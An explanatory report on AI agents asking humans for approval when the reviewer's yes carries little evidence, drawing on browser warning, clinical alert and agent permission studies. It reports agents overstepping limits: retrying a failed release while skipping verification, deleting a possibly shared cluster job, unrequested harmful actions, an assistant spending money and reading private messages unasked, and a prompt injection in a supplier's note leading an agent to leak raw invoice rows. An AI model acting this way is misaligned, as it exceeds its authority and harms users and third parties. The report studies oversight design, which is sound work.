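# Escalating to humans whose answers are predictably unreliable

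## Why agents ask people, and when the answer is worth little

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model receives a goal in ordinary language and a list of tools it may use, such as a file editor, a web browser or the command line of the user's computer. When the model requests a tool, a surrounding program called the harness runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which this loop repeats hundreds of times while the agent has the same privileges on the machine as the person who started it.

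Some of those steps can wipe a drive or send private data to a stranger, so most harnesses stop before certain actions and ask somebody. In an *escalation*, an agent pauses and asks a person or another checker to make a decision. Whoever answers is the *reviewer*. An *approval request* is an escalation in which the agent asks for a yes or no to one proposed action.

Products differ a good deal in when they ask. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, three asked before their built-in tools changed a file in the user's project and three did not. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, worked in a remote browser and gave the user no chance to approve or refuse anything there. Since August 2026, an automated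 check has replaced most approval requests by default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

A typical request is short and technical. In an example that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a user told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex asked permission to run a command and displayed a dense line of script that checked for the file, made the substitution and searched for the result. The user could approve it once, or approve it and not be asked again about that kind of command. Few people could have told from the script that it would change only one word in one file. A short command such as "python3 setup.py", on the other hand, can look routine even though approving it lets any code in that script run.

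### What a yes is supposed to supply

Approval from a reviewer should give an agent three things: knowledge of the risk, knowledge of what the person wants, and authority to proceed. On risk, the reviewer should have considered what the action might break or leak and found it acceptable. The reviewer can grant authority because they own the files, money or account involved, or because the owner has put them in charge.

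Often only the person knows what they want. Michael and Roesner describe a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is wrong for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and for one who never wants to share the details. A person may also want something they have no authority to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case in which a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague, in which case the user's wish would not have given the agent authority to delete it.

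Recognizing danger and establishing consent are separate tasks, and a reviewer can fail at just one of them. When Anthropic's engineers studied the dangerous actions that their automated reviewer had let through, they found that in most cases it had correctly identified the danger but had treated something the user said earlier as permission for an action it did not cover. Human reviewers can fail in the opposite way, by readily giving consent without seeing the danger.

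According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer is effective only with causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (an adequate grasp of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A calm, well-meaning person with a working "deny" button can still lack an adequate grasp of the situation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that overseers are typically experts in the field or people trained to detect AI failures. But an agent's approval request goes to whoever is using the agent.

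### The checkout page

A shop owner with no technical training asks an agent to repair an online checkout that has stopped taking payments. The agent finds that the connection between the shop's server and the company that processes its card payments is failing a step called certificate verification. When the agent turns that step off in a test copy of the site, payments go through again. It could now ask the owner, "Disable certificate verification?"

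When the shop's server sends a payment to the processor, it encrypts the message so that nobody along the way can read it. Encryption alone doesn't confirm who is receiving the message, so the server first checks the recipient's certificate, a digital document that ties an encryption key to a web address and is signed by an organisation that verifies such links. The server checks the signature, the address and the expiry date. If the agent turns this check off, the server still encrypts its messages, but it does so for anyone who answers. Someone who gets between the shop and the processor, for example by controlling a network on the route, can then pose as the processor, read what the shop sends (in some set-ups, card numbers) and pass it along so that the sale still completes.

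The check may be failing for an ordinary reason, such as an expired certificate or an out-of-date list of trusted signers on the shop's server, or because the server has connected to an impostor. The owner can't tell which. They have never needed to learn the terms in the question, and in every case they see only that payments failed before and work now. Any harm would come later, and much of it would fall on customers.

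Yet the owner knows as well as anyone that the checkout has to work, and has as good a claim as anyone to decide what happens to the shop's software. So the owner will say yes, meaning "please get my payments working". An agent that takes this as a judgement that the connection is safe is mistaken, because the owner had no way to judge that.

It is not entirely clear how far the owner's authority extends. Anthropic does not treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, because the user never named that step. By the same standard, the owner's yes covers the repair more clearly than it covers a risk to customers' card details that the owner has not understood. The situation is plausible, since one of the cases Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log involves an agent whose attempt to release new software failed a preliminary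 check, and which then tried again with an option that skips verification.

### Not looking, and looking without being able to judge

An inattentive reviewer may approve a risky action without reading the request, even though they could have judged the risk, while an inexpert reviewer may read it and still be unable to judge. You cannot tell from the approval alone which happened. In a 2026 experiment by Anthropic, most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command. Some may not have read it, and others may have read all of it and seen nothing wrong.

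Inattention is common even among skilled people. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners who use agents about permission requests. Of these, 33.6% said they skim the requests, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee said that careful review "defeats the point of being faster" when there is something to click every ten seconds. These practitioners could presumably judge many of the commands if they read them.

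The inexpert reviewer is harder to spot because they make a real effort. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills working alongside a coding agent. In some tasks the agent delivered code with a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants did some checking beyond the one check the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks with a planted defect, and fixed the defect in 28. One piece of code, for totalling a customer's charges, ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose this, while rerunning the supplied example might not, but a person needs some idea of where billing code goes wrong to think of such a test. In five tasks participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

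Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though one group had only six people and the other seven. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants rated theirs four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. The study does not cleanly separate skill from care. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, so both probably affected the results.

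How much expertise helps also depends on what the request contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the tool, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a security engineer who sees only this request can judge it little better than the shop owner could.

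The distinction between paying attention to a request and understanding it is older than AI agents. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) measured both when Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it. In a survey of 308 users, 17% paid attention to the list during an installation, and 3% correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Requiring three correct answers is a strict test, and 24% of the 25 people in an accompanying laboratory study showed a competent if imperfect understanding. Even so, getting every user to read the list would have left most of them without a competent understanding of it.

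The remedies therefore differ. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) gives designers a checklist that treats noticing a message, understanding it and knowing what to do about it as separate stages. A designer can help an inattentive engineer notice a dangerous request by asking less often or by making it look different from a routine one. Neither change helps the shop owner, who is already reading the message. Showing "Disable certificate verification?" in large red letters would worry the owner without changing the answer. The owner needs an explanation, a question about something the owner does know, or somebody else to answer. But a tired engineer would probably skip a paragraph of explanation.

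Cranor suggests that it may be wiser not to ask people when they have no relevant insight. Early anti-virus programs asked the user what to do about every virus they found, while later ones repaired or quarantined the file by default. But Cranor adds that people sometimes know things that are hard to put into software, such as whether an email attachment is suspicious in context, and a designer who removes the question also loses that knowledge.

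People who lack the expertise to answer an agent's questions can eventually stop paying attention to them. Cranor warns that if ordinary users are often interrupted about hazards they can do nothing about, they may also ignore more serious warnings. After twenty questions she didn't understand, the shop owner has little reason to read the next one.

### Two approval rates and a ratio

Suppose the agent knows that the owner will say yes to anything that promises to bring the payments back. The agent can predict the yes before asking, so hearing it gives no evidence about whether the connection is safe. An answer is evidence about a risk only to the extent that a different answer would have been more likely if the action were dangerous.

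Two rates capture this. The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of harmful or unauthorised requests that a reviewer approves. The *legitimate approval rate* is the share of harmless, authorised requests that the reviewer approves. Hossain and colleagues report the two as a pair because an approval screen could bring the unsafe rate down simply by making people reject everything. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio* of a yes, which is how many times more probable a yes is when the action is safe than when it is unsafe:

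likelihood ratio of a yes = legitimate approval rate ÷ unsafe approval rate

In an invented example, an agent makes 100 requests, 90 harmless and 10 harmful, so the odds that a given request is harmless are 9 to 1 before anyone answers. Anna approves 81 of the harmless requests and 3 of the harmful ones. Her legitimate approval rate is therefore 90% and her unsafe approval rate 30%, which gives her yes a likelihood ratio of 3. Among the requests she approved, harmless ones outnumber harmful ones by 81 to 3, or 27 to 1, which is three times the original odds.

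Ben also approves 81 of the 90 harmless requests, but he approves 9 of the 10 harmful ones. His approval rate is 90% for both kinds, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. The odds that a request he approved is harmless are 81 to 9, the same 9 to 1 that the agent started with. Ben sometimes refuses, so nobody can predict each of his answers with certainty. His answers are still worthless as evidence, because looking at the request would not improve the prediction.

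A reviewer's overall approval rate doesn't show whether they are good at reviewing. Ben approves 90 requests out of 100, and so would a perfect reviewer, who approves all the harmless requests and refuses all the harmful ones. When most requests are harmless, both careful reviewers and people who approve without checking will produce long runs of approvals.

The shop owner's ratio for the certificate question is effectively 1, because the owner would agree as readily if an impostor were on the line as if the certificate had merely expired. If the agent put the chance of an impostor at one in ten before asking, it should still put it at one in ten afterwards. Yet the log now contains a human's approval of the change. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control like this. The reviewer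 is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to do the job, and the record of the review is little evidence that anyone could have caught the problem.

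## How people respond to security warnings and clinical alerts

Web browsers and hospital prescribing systems interrupted people with questions about risk long before AI agents did, and researchers have recorded millions of the responses. A browser warning stops someone from opening a page, and a clinical alert stops a doctor from prescribing a drug, but either person can usually go ahead anyway, much as the user of an agent can approve its request. The *click-through rate* is the share of browser warnings that people proceed past, and an *override* is a decision to go ahead despite a clinical alert.

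Neither figure is quite an unsafe approval rate. The click-through rate would be one if every warning were correct, but when many warnings are false alarms, a high rate may mean that people are careless or that they can tell nothing is wrong.

### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

Some of the earliest evidence concerns the same certificate check that the shop owner's agent planned to disable. Browsers run this check before they open an encrypted page and show a warning if it fails.

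In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues asked 409 people in an online survey how they would respond to browser security warnings, and fewer than half said they would continue to the site. The team then watched 100 people look up information in a laboratory, and most did continue. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) gives the laboratory click-through rates for a bank's website as 90% in Firefox 2, 55% in Firefox 3 and 90% in Internet Explorer 7. For a university library's website, they were 95%, 60% and 100%. The rates differed by 5 to 10 percentage points between the two websites, but on both sites Firefox 3's rate was at least 35 points lower than the other browsers'.

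The laboratory setting probably pushed these numbers up. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group, 80% of Firefox users and 72% of Internet Explorer users clicked through the warning on their bank's site, but more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. People also seem to take more care with their own accounts. In an earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of 57 participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, compared with 36% of those logging in with their own passwords.

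### Twenty-five million warnings in the field

Akhawe and Felt studied how people responded to browser warnings on their own computers. They counted responses to 25,405,944 warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013, using telemetry, the usage data that browsers send back from people who have agreed to share it. They included warnings about certificates, malware (sites that may infect the computer) and phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords), but excluded any that users could not bypass.

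| Type of warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The certificate figure for Firefox is the least reliable because it comes from 10,976 warnings in pre-release versions, compared with 16.7 million in Chrome. People who volunteer their data may also be less cautious than average, so the true rates may have been lower.

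These percentages are out of date. Google shipped a redesigned certificate warning with Chrome 37 in 2014, and the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. The 70.2% figure is a poor predictor of what a browser user will do today, and an even worse one of what an agent's user will do. The comparisons between warnings are more useful, because the same population of users responded very differently to different kinds of warning.

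The clickthrough rates for malware and phishing warnings are close to the true rates of unsafe approval. Both browsers based these warnings on a Google list of dangerous sites that was almost never wrong, so nearly everyone who clicked through was accepting a real danger. This suggests that people approved between 7% and 23% of the dangerous pages they were warned about. The rates for certificate warnings can't be interpreted this way, because a browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a badly configured server.

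People appear to decide once whether to bypass a browser warning, then click as many times as they have to. Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users did. Chrome required one click and Firefox three, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks explain the difference. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users still went ahead more often. And of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. This suggests that adding an "Are you sure?" step will make few people reconsider.

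Some of the gap came from how often each browser showed its warning. By default, Firefox saved a user's decision about a site and did not show the warning again, while Chrome showed it on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who turns back from one suspect site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record one refusal and one click-through, a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome would record one refusal and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%. Chrome also blocked access to some important sites, including PayPal, when their certificates failed, so the warnings its users could bypass were for less important sites on average. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The wording and appearance of the two warnings probably account for some of the rest. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title.

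### Attention and technical skill

In Chrome, 47% of people who clicked through a certificate warning decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took 3.5 seconds. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details".

Some users still thought about what they were clicking. Firefox's last dialog had a box, ticked by default, for storing the exception permanently, and people unticked it 21.3% of the time. In Chrome, where the warning named the problem in its main text, the click-through rate was 81.8% for an untrusted signer, 62.8% for a certificate that named a different site and 57.4% for an expired one. Firefox put those details in its last dialog, where about 80% to 88% of people confirmed whatever the error. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign that Chrome's users were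 reading the text. That may be right, but Firefox users had already clicked twice to get past the warning before they reached the dialog, so the details had less chance to change their decision.

Whether or not people read the warning text, their choices did not match Chrome's ranking of the dangers. When a certificate had several faults, Chrome displayed only the one it ranked most critical. An untrusted signer ranked first, but it was also the fault people ignored most often.

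Akhawe and Felt found that, in several cases, the users they took to be technically skilled were more likely than others to click through browser warnings. They had no direct measure of skill, so they used running Linux or an early test version of the browser as stand-ins. Linux users continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Users of Chrome's nightly test version continued past 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for users of the standard version. But Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did, and Firefox's nightly users clicked through malware warnings about as often as its ordinary users.

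Linux users have some reason to ignore a malware warning, because little malware targets Linux, but that reason doesn't apply to phishing, which depends on fooling the person. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may ignore warnings because they feel more confident, more curious or more patronised. However, nobody validated the two stand-ins for technical skill. In an interview study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, by contrast, advanced users said they would not click through a certificate warning on a bank's site, while novices said they would. The safest conclusion is that designers can't assume expert users will be cautious.

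When Felt and colleagues asked 25 people to install an app on their own Android phones, 42% did not know that the permission list existed, so they never made a decision about it. In an accompanying survey of 308 people, a majority said they had cancelled at least one installation because of permissions. In the laboratory, where the researchers could ask for details, 20% described a specific case. The two groups are different, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of people's own accounts of how carefully they review things.

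### Clinical alerts and the doctors who override them

Prescribing software checks a doctor's order against the patient's record and displays an alert if, for example, the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. Doctors have years of training in the subject of these alerts, so a lack of expertise is less likely to explain their answers than the shop owner's.

Clinicians override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

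It is much less clear how many of those overrides were mistakes. O'Sullivan and colleagues found rates of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), an earlier review of 23 studies covering many kinds of alert, found rates of appropriate overrides ranging from 29.4% to 100%. Pharmacists, physicians and others typically judged appropriateness by comparing the doctor's stated reason with the patient's chart and published guidelines. Assessors within a study usually agreed with each other, so careless marking is unlikely to explain the wide ranges. The studies did, however, use different criteria and look at different alerts.

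Doctors can override two kinds of alert equally often but be wrong far more often about one of them. In one study from that review, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors treating outpatients overrode 77.4% of alerts about drug allergies and 78.0% of alerts about prescribing for patients with weak kidneys. Assessors judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. These figures imply that about 6 in every 100 allergy alerts ended in a mistaken override, compared with about 69 in every 100 kidney alerts.

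Serious harm from overrides seems to be uncommon, though few researchers have looked for it. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care and found that the vast majority were overridden appropriately. It identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after an inappropriate override. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to patients.

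People often blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", but researchers rarely measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue were the cause, doctors would override all kinds of alert at similar rates, relevant or not. In one study they discuss, alerts about drug interactions had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. The doctors may have misjudged how serious the interactions were. If so, explaining the severity better would help more than showing fewer alerts, which might hide some that mattered.

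### Repetition and habituation

*Habituation* means that people pay less attention to a signal as it is repeated. Frequent warnings can also overload people with too many signals at once to consider each properly. Or people may have learned from experience that the signal is usually wrong. These effects are easy to confuse, and all three lead to more overrides, but changing an old alert's appearance addresses only habituation.

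In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate overload from habituation, which they call desensitisation. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 physicians and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and 0.0% of the drug alerts.

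For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder. The drop is proportional, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would, on this estimate, accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

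Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by tracking acceptance of six new reminders month by month. If people simply got used to a reminder, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65 followed that pattern, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

These results favour overload and learned distrust over habituation, but not conclusively. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of others a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard, however, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about considering patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

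Evidence is also mixed on whether people override a larger share of alerts when they receive more of them. Ancker and colleagues mention an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. After one hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, its pharmacists still overrode 86% of alerts, down from 93%.

The browser data are similarly ambiguous. An untrusted signer was the most common certificate error in Chrome, at 56% of warnings. People clicked through 49% of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, whereas it took 2.2 seconds to reach 50% for wrong names and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpreted the faster clicks on untrusted-signer warnings as a sign of warning fatigue, but people may also have already made up their minds about those sites. A site with an untrusted signer produces the error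 on every visit, while an expired certificate often comes as a surprise on a site that used to work.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, has argued that people who ignore security warnings are often being rational. Every warning takes time to read, and heeding a false one also means giving up whatever the person was trying to do. Heeding a warning helps only when the danger is real. If nearly all the warnings are false alarms, these small, certain burdens can add up to more than the rare harm that heeding them would prevent.

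Suppose, for illustration, that one certificate warning in 10,000 signals a real attack, that an attack would take the victim 20 hours to deal with, and that examining a warning properly takes a minute. The expected loss from ignoring a warning is then 20 hours divided by 10,000, or about seven seconds. Examining the warning would take longer than that even if it always gave the right answer, and for most people it wouldn't, which makes it even less worthwhile. If one warning in ten were real, the expected loss would be two hours, and a minute's examination would be well worth the time.

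In 2013, Akhawe and Felt cited a finding that faulty configuration caused false certificate warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites. They accepted that clicking through such warnings may be safe and rational, but worried that so many false ones teach people to treat every certificate warning as a mistake.

Malware warnings were almost never false, so if Herley's argument is right, people should have heeded them more than certificate warnings. They did. Users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome, compared with 33.0% and 70.2% of certificate warnings. This fits the idea that users respond to how reliable a warning is, but it is weak evidence that reliability caused the difference. The two kinds of warning also differed in wording and in the harm they described. In Chrome, certificate warnings were nearly three times as common as malware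 warnings, so frequency could account for some of the difference.

Changes in how often Chrome users clicked through malware warnings suggest that people respond to how credible a warning seems, which they can judge only roughly. Chrome's weekly click-through rate varied between 11.2% and 24.9%, while Firefox's barely changed. When a reputable site loaded something from a dangerous address, such as an infected advertisement, Chrome showed a full malware warning, whereas Firefox silently blocked the dangerous part. Akhawe and Felt think that when a well-known site was affected, Chrome's users trusted the site and disbelieved the warning, which would mean they dismissed accurate warnings as false alarms.

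Herley's reasoning is also limited for agents because it weighs a person's time only against that person's own losses. If the shop owner dismisses a certificate warning, much of the harm may fall on customers, who saved no time by it. The owner's choice could be rational for the owner and still be a poor basis for deciding whether the change is safe.

### What predicts a worthless answer

An answer is not evidence about danger if people give it as readily in dangerous cases as in safe ones. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a pattern close to this in 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024. The alerts concerned ibuprofen-type painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 39% of the alerts when breakdown was moderately reduced and 30% when it was severely reduced.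 They took some account of the risk, but were only about 1.3 times as likely to override an alert in the milder group. Earlier use of such a drug made far more difference. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken one before and 4% for the rest. Earlier use may show that a patient tolerates the drug, or it may just make the prescription feel routine.

People's answers often become easier to predict when they are asked repeatedly, especially if they have already answered the same question. In the records that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode later repeats of it for the same patient 87.9% of the time. For drug alerts, they did so 99.9% of the time. Unless something about the patient has changed, the reply to a repeat of an overridden alert therefore provides almost no new information. A first answer of "accept" was much less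 predictive, since clinicians then overrode 51.9% of later reminders and 58.4% of later drug alerts.

A high false-alarm rate makes people respond less even when they aren't tired. Research on alarms in other settings describes "probability matching", in which people respond to an alarm about as often as they expect a response to be useful. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. Giving that clinician more rest, or cutting the number of alerts without making them more accurate, would not restore trust.

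People tend to treat warnings that look like everyday dialogs as everyday dialogs. Firefox 1.0.1 displayed certificate problems in a small box with options to accept or reject. In a 2006 experiment by Dhamija and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt describe, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through that box without reading it, and only one could later recall what it said, even though the participants knew that the experiment was about telling real sites from fake ones. Firefox 3 replaced the box with a full page, and the click-through rates in *Crying Wolf* were 35 percentage points lower than for Firefox 2. A full page isn't enough, though, since Internet Explorer 7 also had one that let users continue with a single click, and nearly everybody did.

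The last predictor is the lack of a usable alternative. Android's permission screen appeared after the user had chosen an app and pressed "Download", and the user had to either accept every permission or give up the app. Someone who objected to one permission could not refuse just that one, so accepting showed mainly that the person wanted the app. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists "no reasonable alternative" among the reasons doctors give for overriding allergy and interaction alerts. A doctor with no alternative may understand the danger and still prescribe the drug, because the patient needs treatment and the alert has suggested nothing better. The shop owner is in a similar position, since the only other choice is a checkout that takes no payments, but understands less about the danger.

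## How people answer approval requests from AI agents

Two experiments from August 2026 measured what people do when an AI agent asks for permission, and their results seem to conflict. In one, paid testers working with a coding agent approved a dangerous command 86% of the time. In the other, people from outside the software industry supervised an everyday assistant that asked about every step, and they approved only 40% of the actions that went beyond their instructions.

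### One dangerous command per tester

In manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. To see how well people answer such requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command didn't run it. This is a *seeded test request*, a harmless imitation of a dangerous request inserted to see whether the reviewer catches it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

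Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the other 910 approved it. The margin of error for the refusal rate is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. This looks like *approval fatigue*, the loss of scrutiny that comes with answering many approval requests. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the poor result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from their own work, not recognised the danger, or not cared about it in a test.

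The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't show that any one person became less careful. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many got that far, or whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who have seen 50 harmless requests in a row also have some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. One of 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their coding experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

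The 13.6% probably understates how often people would refuse such a command on their own computers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files, customers or employer to protect. Some may have felt safe for that reason, as participants in one laboratory study of browser warnings did. But people who know they are being evaluated sometimes take more care than usual.

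Because each tester answered only one seeded request, the study can't show whether some people are reliably better than others. The result would be the same if one tester in seven caught every dangerous command or if every tester caught one command in seven. In the first case, a designer would benefit from finding the good reviewers and sending them the risky requests.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the study in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default, and a poor result for human reviewers supports that decision. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which is some protection against bias. But the announcement doesn't include the commands, so outsiders can't check whether they were "clearly dangerous". It also doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless requests, so it isn't clear how many of the 143 had spotted the danger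 and how many simply refused a lot.

### Requests and plans in everyday use

According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in real use. In March, Anthropic had put the share at 93%. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rates don't prove that people are careless.

Claude Code can also ask users to approve a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action, so they don't agree to everything the agent proposes. A plan describes the work, and users usually have an opinion about how it should be done.

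The gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure inattention, though. Someone who rejects a plan may see no danger in it and just want the job done differently. Rejecting a plan before work starts is also less disruptive than refusing a command, which holds up a task already under way. And a larger share of the plans probably deserved to be rejected.

Many people have arranged to receive fewer requests, or none. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned requests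 off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off.

The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that people still receive. If users have mostly turned off the routine ones, those that remain should be somewhat riskier than average, which makes the rate more worrying. But the people who left requests on may be more careful than those who turned them off.

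Users approved some seriously harmful actions. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions with the automated reviewer. Since users choose their own mode, part of this difference may come from the kind of work they do in each. The percentages don't apply to sessions that weren't flagged.

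### An everyday assistant and seven things nobody asked for

Most research on approval requests concerns programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited adults in the United States and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Yan registered the analysis plan before collecting the main data, which leaves less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The results cover 113 people, who each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes.

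Every participant supervised the same simulated assistant through one scripted day, which included sorting out an inbox, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary to do what the user asked, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user asked. Some spent money or sent information, and others looked at private data, supposedly to be helpful.

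Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- In the first group, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions as it came up.
- In the second, a model had sorted the actions in advance. It let eight run and passed ten to the 44 participants, including all seven unauthorised ones.
- In the third, 35 people first wrote their own rules. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. Five harmless actions belonged to no category and ran automatically.

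All three groups saw the same one-line descriptions, which used everyday words and included the amount, recipient or data involved. Participants saw the tool's technical name only if they opened a "more info" box. For each unauthorised action, the table gives the share of requests that participants approved.

| Unauthorised action | Asked about every action | Model sorted actions first | Participants wrote rules |
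|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for 12 dollars | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for 25 dollars | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
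| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People in the first group approved 94.1% of the necessary actions but 40.3% of the unauthorised ones. Without the phone call to the airport, the second rate drops to about 32%. They spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which is enough to read one line and think about it.

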